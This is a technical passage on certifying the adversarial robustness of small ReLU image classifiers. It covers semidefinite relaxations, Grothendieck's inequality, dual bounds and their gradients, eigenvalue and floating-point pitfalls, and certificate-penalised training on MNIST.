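The difference can be much larger than in the two-unit network. The spectral bound lets the attacker move the full distance $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ in the direction to which the network is most sensitive, even if no point in the box lies that far in that direction. Suppose a network has a single hidden unit that depends on only one of 784 pixels, with a weight of 1. The attacker can raise the output by at most $\epsilon$, which is exactly the bound the semidefinite relaxation gives, while the spectral bound is $\epsilon\sqrt{784} = 28\epsilon$.

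Raghunathan and colleagues compared the bounds on five MNIST networks, each with 500 hidden units and trained in a different way. The semidefinite bound was the tightest on all five. It came fairly close to the PGD attack error on a network trained with a Frobenius penalty, but PGD often succeeded against that network, so there was little robustness to certify. On the adversarially trained network, the semidefinite bound was much tighter than the other two but still far above the attack error. The researchers call the bounds too high to be meaningful for general networks.

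### What Grothendieck's inequality guarantees

Raghunathan and colleagues offered no limit on how much the relaxation adds. Wang and colleagues supplied one in 2022, using a theorem that Alexander Grothendieck proved in the 1950s. For a matrix $B$ of real numbers, compare two maxima:

$$\mathrm{OPT}(B) = \max_{x_i,\, z_j \in \{-1,1\}} \sum_{i,j} B_{ij}\, x_i z_j, \qquad \mathrm{SDP}(B) = \max_{|p_i| = |q_j| = 1} \sum_{i,j} B_{ij}\; p_i \cdot q_j.$$

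Grothendieck's inequality states that $\mathrm{SDP}(B) \le K_G\, \mathrm{OPT}(B)$ for a single constant $K_G$ that works for every matrix of every size.

To apply Grothendieck's inequality, we attach $A\mathbf{1}$ to $A$ as an extra column and call the result $B$. The signs $x_i$ stand for $t$, and the signs $z_j$ stand for $s$ and the constant. The quadratic problem then has value $\frac12\mathrm{OPT}(B)$ and its relaxation has value $\frac12\mathrm{SDP}(B)$, so the relaxation's value is at most $K_G$ times that of the quadratic problem.

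The usual proof of an upper bound on $K_G$ turns vectors back into signs by drawing a random hyperplane through the origin and replacing each vector with 1 or −1 according to which side it lies on. If two unit vectors have inner product $\rho$, the product of their signs is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$ on average. If this average were a fixed fraction of $\rho$, the random signs would achieve that fraction of $\mathrm{SDP}(B)$ on average, and some choice of signs would do at least as well.

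The arcsine is not linear, so Jean-Louis Krivine first replaced the vectors with new ones whose inner products are $\sin(c\rho)$, where $c = \ln(1 + \sqrt{2}) \approx 0.881$. The average product of signs is then exactly $\frac{2c}{\pi}\rho \approx 0.561\rho$. Therefore $\mathrm{OPT}(B) \ge 0.561\;\mathrm{SDP}(B)$, so $K_G \le 1/0.561 \approx 1.782$.

Wang and colleagues quote the upper limit as 1.783. Two computer-assisted proofs have since lowered it slightly. Heilman, Jones and Malavolta (2026), in *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant*, prove that $K_G$ lies between 1.773 and 1.7799, and their numerical search suggests a value near 1.779. Peng (2026), in *Certified Fourier rounding for the real Grothendieck inequality*, gives an upper limit of 1.77987164. Since the lower limit is 1.773, further work on the constant can barely improve the guarantee for networks.

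The guarantee implies that if the semidefinite bound certifies an image only up to some $\epsilon$, the exact maximum of the quadratic problem could certify it up to at most $1.78\epsilon$.

The guarantee for MAXCUT is much better. The earlier example with three numbers is equivalent to MAXCUT on a triangle, where at most two of the three links can run between the two groups. The relaxation gives 2.25, which is 12.5% too high. As Heilman and colleagues recall, the true maximum for any graph is at least 0.878 times the relaxed one, so the relaxed value is never more than 14% too high. That proof relies on the special form of the matrices that describe graphs. The weights of a network can form almost any matrix, for which only the weaker constant holds.

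### Why a better algorithm is unlikely

In 2009 Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer showed that, if the unique games conjecture is true, approximating $\mathrm{OPT}(B)$ within any fixed factor below $K_G$ is NP-hard. In that case, no relaxation that can be solved in polynomial time has a worst-case factor smaller than $K_G$, which is at most about 1.78, unless P = NP.

The unique games conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns puzzles in which every variable takes one of a fixed number of values. Each constraint links two variables, and each value of one allows exactly one value of the other. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find, because choosing a value for one variable determines the values of all variables connected to it. But according to the conjecture, with enough values per variable, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some assignment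 satisfies almost all the constraints from puzzles in which every assignment fails almost all of them.

An unreleased OpenAI model proved the conjecture, and the company published the proof in October 2026. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes a version for the proof checker Lean that covers the full statement in 475 files. Raghavendra and Steurer's result is therefore now unconditional. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that, for a range of optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than semidefinite programming is now known to be NP-hard. MAXCUT is one of these problems, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also lists a separate, direct proof for it.

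The hardness result for arbitrary matrices also holds for the quadratic problem for networks. For any matrix $B$, we can build a network with two hidden units for each column of $B$. Both units have that column as their input weights, but their output weights are 1 and −1, so $A = (B, -B)$. On the original scale from 0 to 1, the difference between the two activations in a pair can take any value from −1 to 1. The quadratic problem for this network therefore has the value $\mathrm{OPT}(B)$, and an algorithm that beat the factor $K_G$ on all networks would beat it on all matrices.

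But each pair of units in this network cancels, so its output is zero for every input and no attack can change it. A verifier that detected the cancellation could certify the network immediately. The hardness result therefore limits how well anyone can solve the quadratic problem in polynomial time, but it does not rule out tighter certificates that don't rely on that problem.

### Measurements on MNIST

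The factor of 1.78 is a bound for the worst possible matrices, and the relaxation may be tighter on trained networks. Wang and colleagues searched for the steepest gradients on MNIST networks with 8 to 256 hidden units, all of which classified more than 92% of the test images correctly after ten passes through the training images. They also bounded the gradient of the score for the digit 8 with GeoLIP, their program for solving the relaxation, and with two other methods.

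| Hidden units | Exact maximum of the quadratic problem | Largest gradient found by sampling | Semidefinite relaxation | LiPopt | Norm product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 134.76 | 134.76 | 142.19 | 180.38 | 411.90 |
| 16 | 175.24 | 175.24 | 185.18 | 259.44 | 578.54 |
| 64 | – | 253.89 | 287.60 | 510.00 | 1,207.70 |
| 128 | – | 266.22 | 346.27 | 780.46 | 2,004.34 |
| 256 | – | 306.98 | 425.04 | 1,011.65 | 2,697.38 |

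The norm product multiplies a norm of the first layer's weights by a norm of the second's, as the spectral bound does. LiPopt, a tool from 2020, treats the problem as maximising a polynomial and relaxes it to linear programs. A higher setting would tighten its bounds, but Wang and colleagues projected that one such calculation would take at least 200 hours even for eight hidden units.

Where the exact maximum is available, the relaxation exceeds it by 5.5% and 5.7%, far less than the guarantee permits and also less than the 21% in the two-unit network. For wider networks, the only comparison is with sampled gradients, and the gap grows to 13%, 30% and 38%. The relaxation may be getting looser with width, but the sampling is also getting less thorough. A network with 16 units has 65,536 activation patterns, fewer than the 200,000 inputs in the sample. A network with 256 units has about $10^{77}$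 patterns, and a random search could easily miss the steepest one.

The other two bounds loosen faster as the network widens. The norm product is 2.9 times the semidefinite bound at 8 hidden units and 6.3 times at 256, while the ratio for LiPopt rises from 1.3 to 2.4. The certified $\epsilon$ is inversely proportional to the slope limit, so at 256 units a score difference that could be certified up to $\epsilon = 0.06$ with the semidefinite bound would be certified only to less than 0.01 with the norm product.

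The computation is also manageable at these sizes. Trying every pattern took 4.8 seconds for 16 units, but the same search for 64 units would take tens of millions of years. GeoLIP took 22 seconds for 16 units and 71 seconds for 256. Solving a dual version of the program gave the same bounds to two decimal places but took 976 seconds for the widest network. (Wang and colleagues also relax the corresponding problem for ℓ2 perturbations, where the factor is 1.25 and the dual turns out to be the method LipSDP.)

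A fairly tight bound can still be too high to certify anything. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, a gradient bound of 425 allows the score to rise by 42.5. No improvement in the relaxation can bring a global bound below 307, because sampling found a gradient of that size in the network, and even a bound of 307 would allow a rise of 30.7.

### Slack that the guarantee leaves out

Grothendieck's inequality compares the relaxation only with the quadratic problem, so it does not account for the slack already in the quadratic problem. For the toy network with two identical hidden units, the relaxed objective is $\frac12|q_1 - q_2|$, whose maximum is 1. The quadratic problem also has value 1, so the relaxation adds no slack here. But the true rise is zero, so no constant multiple of it can bound either value.

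The relaxation can also loosen a bound that is already loose. In the two-unit network at $(-1, 0)$ with $\epsilon = 0.4$, where the true rise is again zero, it increases the bound from 0.8 to 0.97.

The relaxation is also loose because $M$ does not include the biases, the constants that most networks add to the input of each hidden unit. Biases help determine which units can be on together. If both units in the two-unit network had a bias of −10, no input with features between −1 and 1 could switch either on, but the slope limit would still be 2.414. Wang and colleagues point out that finding the true Lipschitz constant would require the biases.

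A general guarantee of how close the relaxation comes to the true Lipschitz constant seems unattainable. Jordan and Dimakis showed that it is NP-hard to approximate the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network within any constant factor under ℓ∞ perturbations. Wang and colleagues instead prove a guarantee that compares the relaxation with the quadratic problem.

The guarantee can still help identify where the slack in a given network's bound comes from. If an exact solution of the quadratic problem could certify an image at $\epsilon = 0.1$, the semidefinite bound must certify it at $0.1/1.78 \approx 0.056$. An image that the semidefinite bound fails to certify at 0.056 would therefore remain uncertified at 0.1 even if the relaxation were exact. The check requires no new optimisation, because the slope limits do not depend on $\epsilon$. For the adversarially trained network, it would show at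 most how many of the missing certificates a better solution of the quadratic problem could recover.

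## The dual bound and its derivative

During training, every change to the weights produces a new semidefinite program. Instead of solving each one, Raghunathan and colleagues work with its dual, a minimisation over $D = d + m + 1$ free numbers $c$, one for each row of $M$:

$$\max_{P \succeq 0,\; P_{jj} \le 1} \langle M, P\rangle \;=\; \min_{c}\;\Bigl[\, D\,\lambda^+_{\max}\bigl(M - \mathrm{diag}(c)\bigr) + \sum_j \max(c_j, 0)\Bigr].$$

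Here $\mathrm{diag}(c)$ is the diagonal matrix with the entries of $c$ on its diagonal, and $\lambda^+_{\max}$ is the larger of 0 and the largest eigenvalue. Multiplying the bracket by $\epsilon/4$ gives an upper bound on how much the margin can rise.

### Deriving the dual

The derivation first adds the constraint that the trace of $P$, the sum of its diagonal entries, is at most $D$. This constraint is redundant at first, because there are $D$ diagonal entries and each is at most 1. It keeps $P$ bounded after the next step removes the limits on the individual entries.

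That step replaces each limit $P_{jj} \le 1$ with a price $c_j \ge 0$ on exceeding it. The result is the Lagrangian,

$$\langle M, P\rangle + \sum_j c_j\,(1 - P_{jj}).$$

Suppose the nonnegative multipliers $c_j$ are chosen after $P$ to minimise the total. If some $P_{jj}$ is above 1, raising $c_j$ makes the total arbitrarily negative. If no $P_{jj}$ is above 1, setting every multiplier to zero minimises the total. Maximising this minimum over $P$ is therefore the original problem.

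Now let the opponent move first. This can only help the maximiser, so the value can only go up. In this case it stays the same, by a minimax theorem that applies because the Lagrangian is linear in $P$ and in $c$ and the permitted matrices $P$ form a closed, bounded, convex set. For fixed prices, the maximiser faces

$$\sum_j c_j + \max_{P \succeq 0,\; \mathrm{tr}(P) \le D} \langle M - \mathrm{diag}(c),\, P\rangle.$$

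Any positive semidefinite $P$ is a sum of terms $w_k u_k u_k^\top$, where the $u_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors and the weights $w_k \ge 0$ add up to the trace of $P$. Each term contributes $w_k u_k^\top(M - \mathrm{diag}(c))u_k$, which is at most $w_k$ times the largest eigenvalue of $M - \mathrm{diag}(c)$. The best $P$ puts all of the allowed trace $D$ on the top eigenvector, or is zero if all eigenvalues are negative, which gives the term $D\,\lambda^+_{\max}$.

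The last step removes the condition $c_j \ge 0$ by replacing $c_j$ with $\max(c_j, 0)$ in the sum. The minimum is unchanged, because raising a negative entry to zero then does not change the sum and cannot increase the eigenvalue. An optimiser can now vary $c$ without constraints.

Leaving out the trace constraint gives the more usual dual, which minimises $\sum_j c_j$ over non-negative $c$ for which $\mathrm{diag}(c) - M$ is positive semidefinite. A gradient step can easily break that last condition. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, restore it by adding the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue of $\mathrm{diag}(c) - M$ to every entry of $c$. This increases the sum by $D$ times that magnitude, so for non-negative $c$ it gives the same formula.

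### Why every choice of c is a proof

The minimax theorem matters only for tightness. Validity has a much shorter proof, which does not mention semidefinite programs at all. Take any $c$ and any $y$ with entries between −1 and 1. Then

$$y^\top M y \;=\; y^\top\bigl(M - \mathrm{diag}(c)\bigr)y + \sum_j c_j y_j^2 \;\le\; D\,\lambda^+_{\max}\bigl(M - \mathrm{diag}(c)\bigr) + \sum_j \max(c_j, 0),$$

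because the squared length of $y$ is at most $D$ and each $y_j^2$ lies between 0 and 1. The quadratic problem therefore never exceeds the bracket, whatever $c$ is, and neither does the true rise in the margin.

At every training step, the weights and the current $c$ give a proven bound for that network, so training can stop at any point. The dual variables also need only modest storage. For the MNIST networks, each pair of classes needs 1,285 dual variables, so the 45 pairs need 57,825, compared with 397,000 weights in the network.

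### A certificate to check by hand

For the two-unit network, $D = 5$ and the rows of $M$ belong to $(1, t_1, t_2, s_1, s_2)$. The best choice of dual variables is

$$c = (2,\; 2+\sqrt2,\; \sqrt2,\; \sqrt2,\; \sqrt2).$$

To check it, write $\tau$ for the first coordinate and let $p = (s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $q = (s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$, so that $p^2 + q^2 = s_1^2 + s_2^2$. In these coordinates,

$$y^\top M y = 4\tau t_1 + 2\sqrt2\, t_1 p + 2\sqrt2\, t_2 q.$$

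Subtracting this from $\sum_j c_j y_j^2$ and collecting terms leaves

$$y^\top\bigl(\mathrm{diag}(c) - M\bigr)y = 2(\tau - t_1)^2 + \sqrt2\,(t_1 - p)^2 + \sqrt2\,(t_2 - q)^2.$$

A sum of squares is never negative, so $M - \mathrm{diag}(c)$ has no positive eigenvalue and the eigenvalue term vanishes. The entries of $c$ sum to $4 + 4\sqrt2$, and a quarter of that is $1 + \sqrt2$, so the bound is $(1 + \sqrt2)\epsilon \approx 2.414\epsilon$. No other $c$ gives a smaller bound, because the vectors in the earlier example reach the same value in the primal.

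Other choices give weaker but equally valid bounds:

| Dual variables c | Largest eigenvalue, or 0 if negative | Sum of c | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2.449 | 0 | 3.062ε |
| (2, 3, 1, 1, 1) | 0.414 | 8 | 2.518ε |
| (2, 3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 0 | 10 | 2.5ε |
| (2, 2+√2, √2, √2, √2) | 0 | 9.657 | 2.414ε |

The third row rounds the best $c$ upwards, which needs no new proof: it only adds further squares to the sum.

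Setting $c = 0$ puts no penalty on any entry and gives a looser bound than even the spectral bound of $2.828\epsilon$. The top eigenvector of $M$ is $u = (2, \sqrt6, 0, 1, 1)/\sqrt{12}$, with eigenvalue $\sqrt6$. The maximum is reached at $5uu^\top$, whose diagonal is $(1.67,\, 2.5,\, 0,\, 0.42,\, 0.42)$. The entry for the square of $t_1$ is therefore 2.5, although $t_1$ is a sign and its square is at most 1. Increasing the entry of $c$ that corresponds to $t_1$ removes this excess.

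### The derivative with respect to the weights

The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix $B$ is the maximum of $u^\top B u$ over unit vectors $u$. If $u$ stays fixed, a small change $dB$ in $B$ changes $u^\top B u$ by $u^\top dB\, u$. The maximizing $u$ also moves, but this has no first-order effect because $u$ is at a maximum. So if the top unit eigenvector $u$ is unique up to sign, the derivative of the largest eigenvalue with respect to $B$ is $uu^\top$.

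The chain rule carries this to the weights. Split $u$ into its first entry $\alpha$, the entries $g_1, \dots, g_d$ that belong to $t$, and the entries $h_1, \dots, h_m$ that belong to $s$. Since $A_{ij} = W_{ji}v_j$, the eigenvalue is

$$\lambda_{\max} = 2\sum_{i,j} g_i\, W_{ji}\, v_j\, (\alpha + h_j) - \sum_k c_k u_k^2.$$

Write $\beta$ for the bound on the rise in the margin, $\epsilon/4$ times the bracket. When the largest eigenvalue is positive, the derivatives are

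$$\frac{\partial \beta}{\partial W_{ji}} = \frac{\epsilon D}{2}\, v_j\, g_i\,(\alpha + h_j), \qquad \frac{\partial \beta}{\partial v_j} = \frac{\epsilon D}{2}\,(\alpha + h_j)\sum_i W_{ji}\, g_i.$$

The derivative with respect to $v$ passes to the incorrect class's row of $V$ with a plus sign and to the correct class's row with a minus sign. Dathathri and colleagues point out that software only needs to compute the eigenvector and treat it as a constant, and automatic differentiation can then compute the derivatives.

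At $c = 0$, the two-unit network has $\alpha = 0.577$, $g = (0.707, 0)$ and $h = (0.289, 0.289)$. The derivative of the bound is $1.531\epsilon$ with respect to each weight on the first feature and each output weight, and 0 with respect to each weight on the second feature. By direct calculation, raising $W_{11}$ from 1 to 1.1 raises the bound from $3.062\epsilon$ to $3.217\epsilon$, close to the $3.215\epsilon$ predicted by the derivative.

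The two zeros are misleading because the second feature matters. If $W_{12}$ grows from 1 to $1 + \delta$, the attacker can raise the output by $(2+\delta)\epsilon$ instead of $2\epsilon$. A poor $c$ loosens the bound and also gives a poor direction for changing the weights, which is a reason to improve $c$ during training instead of fixing it at the start.

The derivative for a positive $c_k$ is

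$$\frac{\partial\beta}{\partial c_k} = \frac{\epsilon}{4}\bigl(1 - D u_k^2\bigr).$$

Gradient descent therefore raises $c_k$ whenever $u_k^2$, that entry's share of the eigenvector's squared length, exceeds $1/D$. At the starting point $c = (1,1,1,1,1)$, the bound is still $3.062\epsilon$, because equal entries lower the eigenvalue term by as much as they raise the sum. One step that subtracts $1 - Du_k^2$ from each entry gives $c = (1.67,\, 2.5,\, 0,\, 0.42,\, 0.42)$, and the bound falls to $2.776\epsilon$. The top eigenvector is now a different one, with zeros for the constant and the first feature, so the next step will depend only on the second feature.

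### Kinks at the best bound

That jump comes from a kink in the bound. The largest eigenvalue is the maximum of several smoothly varying eigenvalues, and its slope changes abruptly where the top two cross. A random matrix almost never has a repeated top eigenvalue, but minimisation tends to produce one, because it lowers the top eigenvalue until it meets the next and then has to lower both.

In the two-unit network, the three squares in the hand-checked certificate all vanish when $\tau = t_1 = p$ and $t_2 = q$. These conditions define a plane, so the top eigenvalue, zero, has multiplicity two. Raising the third entry of $c$ by a small amount $\delta$ increases the bound by $0.25\delta\epsilon$, and lowering it by $\delta$ increases the bound by $0.375\delta\epsilon$, so the bound has a kink at this $c$ and is not differentiable there.

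An eigenvector routine still returns an answer, namely some unit vector in the plane. The derivatives for the weights depend on which one it returns:

| Eigenvector used | $W_{11}$ | $W_{12}$ | $W_{21}$ | $W_{22}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.577, 0.577, 0, 0.408, 0.408) | 1.423ε | 0 | 1.423ε | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0.707, 0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 0.884ε | 0 | −0.884ε |
| Three fifths of the first row plus two fifths of the second | 0.854ε | 0.354ε | 0.854ε | −0.354ε |

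The last row is the derivative of the best possible bound, with $c$ readjusted after each change to the weights. Neither eigenvector alone gives this derivative. An optimiser that takes many small steps can approximate the mixture by alternating between the two eigenvectors, though it may zigzag.

Larger problems have more severe kinks. *A simple Newton method for local nonsmooth optimization* (2019) minimises the top eigenvalue of random 25-by-25 matrices with 50 adjustable coefficients, and in a typical run the top eigenvalue at the minimum is repeated six times. Asl and Overton (2020), in *Behavior of Limited Memory BFGS when Applied to Nonsmooth Functions*, study a dual of the same form for the MAXCUT relaxation. On a graph with 800 points, the eigenvalue at the optimum is repeated 13 times. Rounding errors make it hard to tell whether two eigenvalues are equal, so Asl and Overton do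 not try to detect kinks and instead use whatever gradient the software returns.

How well this works depends on the optimiser. The optimal value in Asl and Overton's problem is 12,083.2. After at most 10,000 evaluations, BFGS, which builds a full matrix of curvature estimates, came within one part in a million of that value. A version that stores only the last five steps ended 0.5% too high. The plain subgradient method, which follows the returned gradient with steps of size $1/k$, was still about 100% too high. BFGS is impractical for training the network's 397,000 weights, because its matrix would need about 160 billion entries.

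So the certificate that Raghunathan and colleagues call differentiable is differentiable almost everywhere. The kinks can slow the search for a good $c$, but they cannot invalidate a bound. They also had little effect in the MNIST experiments, where the $c$ found during training gave bounds very close to those from fully solving the semidefinite programs.

### Eigenvalues that come out too small

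The proof requires an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}(B)$, but fast algorithms give a lower bound. The Lanczos method, which Raghunathan and colleagues used in training, repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by $B$ and looks for the unit vector $u$ that maximizes $u^\top B u$ among combinations of the results. This value is at most $\lambda_{\max}(B)$ for any unit vector. Power iteration, a simpler method that keeps only the latest vector, also gives a lower bound. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) warns that a slope limit computed this way is not an upper bound.

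A bad starting vector can produce a false certificate even for the two-unit network. Suppose the search starts from $(0,0,1,0,0)$ at $c = 0$. Multiplying by $M$ gives $(0,0,0,1,-1)$, and multiplying again gives $(0,0,2,0,0)$, so the search stays on the second feature. It finds the eigenvalue $\sqrt2$ and gives a bound of $1.768\epsilon$, below the true rise of $2\epsilon$. A random start almost always avoids this problem, but convergence is slow when the top two eigenvalues are close, as they are for a good $c$. The factor $D$ then magnifies the error. With 1,285 rows, an eigenvalue that is 0.001 too small lowers the bound by $0.32\epsilon$.

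A slightly wrong eigenvector is harmless in a gradient step. Raghunathan and colleagues used Lanczos for this step and switched to a full singular value decomposition when Lanczos failed to converge because the gap between eigenvalues was small. The eigenvalue in a reported certificate needs more care, so Dathathri and colleagues recompute it with a full eigendecomposition at the end. This took five minutes on a large convolutional network, compared with 0.2 seconds for one Lanczos iteration of their solver, although the two methods gave very close values. A full decomposition takes little time for a matrix with 1,285 rows.

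Other methods approach the largest eigenvalue from above. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, then takes the matching root of the Frobenius norm. The result is never less than the spectral norm. For $M$ in the two-unit network, the Frobenius norm itself gives a bound of $5\epsilon$. One, two and three squarings give $3.74\epsilon$, $3.34\epsilon$ and $3.20\epsilon$, which are all valid bounds and approach $3.062\epsilon$. For other choices of $c$, a large negative eigenvalue could dominate the norm, so one would first add a constant to the diagonal and then subtract it from the result.

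Another check, based on the sum of squares, is to round $c$ up slightly and then complete the square one variable at a time (Cholesky factorisation). If this succeeds in exact arithmetic, $\mathrm{diag}(c) - M$ has no negative eigenvalue, and the bound is $\epsilon/4$ times the sum of the entries of $c$.

Rounding in the deployed network can make a certificate false even when its slope limit is exact, and Murray (2026) shows in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that the looseness of the bound does not absorb the error. Murray studies certificates that, like the gradient certificate, multiply the size of the perturbation by a limit on the slope, and finds counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified program that uses exact arithmetic. Someone who controls the weights can make that program issue false certificates for ordinary test images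 at standard perturbation limits. The remedy keeps the real-number slope limit and adds a separate bound on how far rounding can move the outputs for any permitted perturbation.

Errors in the certifier's own code are a separate risk, which formal verification addresses. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a program that computes slope limits once and then checks each output against them, with machine-checked proofs for both stages. The work leaves some floating-point problems open.

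### Differentiating through a solver instead

The alternative is to solve the semidefinite program at each training step and differentiate the result. Agrawal, Barratt and colleagues show how to do this for a broad class of convex problems that includes semidefinite programs in *Differentiating Through a Cone Program* (2019). They write the optimality conditions as a system of equations and use the implicit function theorem to find how the solution shifts when the coefficients change. The method requires a unique solution and an invertible linear system. When the system is not invertible, the software described in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (2019) returns a heuristic least-squares substitute for the derivative.

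In one example from Agrawal and colleagues, with a 300-by-300 matrix and 100 constraints, solving the program took 195.7 seconds and differentiating its optimal value took another 191.7. The certificate can avoid the second computation if the optimal matrix $P$ is unique, because it depends only on the optimal value, and by the envelope theorem the derivative of that value with respect to $M$ is $P$ itself. In the two-unit network, for example, the optimal $P$ has rank two and weights the two eigenvectors 3 to 2, which produces the mixture in the last row of the table above. General methods are worth the extra time when a loss depends on the solution in some other way.

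The newest methods handle repeated eigenvalues better and run faster. *dOPT* (Yang, Magoon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the program near its solution with a simpler one that has the same derivatives, and it works when the optimal matrix has several zero eigenvalues. For 100-by-100 matrices, differentiation took 6.9 seconds, compared with 115 seconds for CVXPYLayers, a widely used package based on the 2019 work. At 150 by 150, CVXPYLayers failed on every problem. The new method does not speed up solving the original program, which took 15 seconds at the smaller size and accounts for most of the running time.

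For the MNIST networks, computing one exact gradient over all 45 pairs of classes would have taken the eight hours of solving mentioned earlier, whereas the dual requires only one top eigenvector per pair.

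## Training a network with the certificate as a penalty

Ordinary training does not limit how steeply a network's margins can rise, so certificates for the trained network are usually useless. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore add the dual bound to the training loss. Training then favours weights that classify the images correctly and have a low bound.

### The penalised objective

The full training problem is

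$$\min_{W,\,V,\,c}\;\; L(W,V) + \sum_{i<j} \lambda^{ij}\Bigl[\,D\,\lambda^+_{\max}\bigl(M^{ij} - \mathrm{diag}(c^{ij})\bigr) + \sum_k \max(c^{ij}_k, 0)\Bigr].$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss on the training images, and the sum runs over all pairs of classes. Each pair has its own dual variables $c^{ij}$, a positive penalty weight $\lambda^{ij}$, and its own matrix $M^{ij}$, which depends on $W$ and $V$. Changing $c$ tightens the bound for the current network, and changing $W$ and $V$ gives a network with a lower bound. Both reduce the same total, so a single optimiser can update $c$, $W$ and $V$ together.

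The bracket is four times the slope limit $S^{ij}$, which is the most the margin between the two classes can rise per unit of $\epsilon$. It contains neither the images nor $\epsilon$, so the penalty, like weight decay, depends only on the weights. The perturbation limit matters only in choosing $\lambda^{ij}$.

A low slope limit is not enough by itself, because an image has a certificate only for $\epsilon$ below its lead (the correct score minus the incorrect one) divided by the slope limit. Dividing $V$ by ten divides both the slope limits and the leads by ten, so the range of certified $\epsilon$ stays the same. The classification loss therefore has to fix the scale. Raghunathan and colleagues use the hinge loss, which is zero if the correct class leads every other class by at least 1, and otherwise equals 1 minus the smallest lead. An image whose smallest lead is exactly 1 has a certificate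 at $\epsilon = 0.1$ if its slope limits are below 10.

With the hinge loss, the right penalty weights turn the objective into an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Take a training image of class $y$, and let $i$ be the incorrect class with the highest bound on its margin, $f^i(x) - f^y(x) + \epsilon S^{iy}$. Call $(i, y)$ the binding pair for that image. The hinge loss never rises faster than the largest margin, so the worst-case hinge loss on the image is at most its ordinary hinge loss plus $\epsilon S^{iy}$. Averaging over the training set gives

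$$\text{worst-case hinge loss} \;\le\; \text{hinge loss} + \epsilon \sum_{i<j} w^{ij} S^{ij},$$

where $w^{ij}$ is the share of training images for which $(i,j)$ is the binding pair. If $L$ is the average hinge loss, the right-hand side is the training objective with $\lambda^{ij} = \epsilon w^{ij}/4$.

Raghunathan and colleagues arrived at similar weights by experiment. They first gave every pair the same weight, 0.05, and noticed that some pairs were binding much more often than others. They then made each weight proportional to $w^{ij}$, with a tuned constant. If one pair of digits is binding for 6% of the images and another for 0.1%, the first pair's slope limit gets 60 times the weight of the second's. The new weights lowered both the PGD error and the certified error.

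The penalty is separate from the classification loss, so it affects the weights even when every image's lead is already large enough to withstand an attack. Suppose an image has a lead of 10 and a slope limit of 20. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ an attacker can reduce the lead by at most 2, so the worst-case hinge loss is zero. The training objective still penalises that possible reduction.

### One training step

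At each step, the software computes the hinge loss and its gradient on a batch of training images. It then picks one of the ten digits at random and takes the nine pairs that contain it. For each pair, it builds $M^{ij}$ from the current weights, subtracts $\mathrm{diag}(c^{ij})$ and finds the top eigenvector of the result with the Lanczos method. This eigenvector gives the derivatives of the penalty with respect to $W$, $V$ and $c^{ij}$. The software then updates all three with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter.

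Using all 45 pairs of digits at each step would require computing 45 eigenvectors. Drawing one digit at random and using only the nine pairs that contain it saves four fifths of this work. Each pair has a one-in-five chance of being used at each step, because it contains two of the ten digits. The dual variables of the other 36 pairs stay the same while the weights change. They still give valid bounds for the new weights if the eigenvalues are recomputed, but the bounds may be looser. The eigenvector work does not depend on the batch size, since the penalty does not involve the images.

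The learning rate starts at $10^{-3}$ and falls by a factor of ten every 30 epochs (passes through the training set) until it reaches $10^{-5}$. The penalty weights are reset every 20 epochs using a new count of the binding pairs. Between resets the weights are slightly out of date, so the inequality above may not hold exactly. This affects only the direction of training, because the certificates use the slope limits, not the penalty weights.

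With the dual values, one can also track the certified error from epoch to epoch without solving a semidefinite program. Raghunathan and colleagues did this to monitor training and tune its settings.

### The 2018 experiment on MNIST

The experiment compared five ways of training the same network, with 500 hidden units. Wider networks were not much more accurate.

| Training | Classification loss | Added term |
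|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Cross-entropy | None |
| Frobenius penalty | Hinge | 0.08 × (Frobenius norm of $W$ + length of $v$) |
| Spectral penalty | Hinge | 0.09 × (spectral norm of $W$ + length of $v$) |
| Adversarial | Cross-entropy | 0.5 × loss on images attacked with PGD |
| Certificate penalty | Hinge | Weighted dual bounds |

The researchers chose each method's settings, including the loss function, based on the PGD error at $\epsilon = 0.1$. For adversarial training they used a stronger attacker than the one in the test, with 40 steps and perturbations of up to 0.3. They also kept the loss on clean images in the objective, because this worked better than training on attacked images alone.

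To measure attack error, they ran PGD from five random starting points per image. They maximised the cross-entropy loss even against networks trained with the hinge loss, because PGD on the hinge loss had not worked well.

The network trained with the certificate penalty misclassified 4.2% of the clean test images. PGD at $\epsilon = 0.1$ raised the error to 15% or 16% (the paper gives both figures), and the certified error was 35%. Roughly 2,000 of the 10,000 test images therefore withstood PGD but were not certified as safe. FGSM and the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack also failed on most images, although training used no attacks.

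Networks trained with the Frobenius and spectral penalties did much worse. PGD alone gave them error rates above 35%, the certified upper bound for any attack on the network trained with the certificate as a penalty. Both penalties limit the size of the weights, but they correspond to looser bounds, so they are a poorer guide to which weights matter.

Adversarial training gave the lowest PGD error, 11%, but the network had no useful certificate. The network's true worst-case error may well be lower than that of the penalised network. Because 16% is not much worse than 11%, Raghunathan and colleagues infer that a network with one hidden layer is hard to make robust by any method. They think this explains most of the gap in robustness between their networks and the larger network of Madry and colleagues, which had a worst attack error of 11% at three times the perturbation limit.

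That comparison concerns attack error and explains little of the gap between 16% and 35%. Most of the gap came from looseness in the certificate. A tighter certificate in Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, lowered the certified error of the same network to 20% without changing its weights.

The dual variables from training gave almost the same certified error as solving the semidefinite programs, so only the other four networks needed the eight hours of solving.

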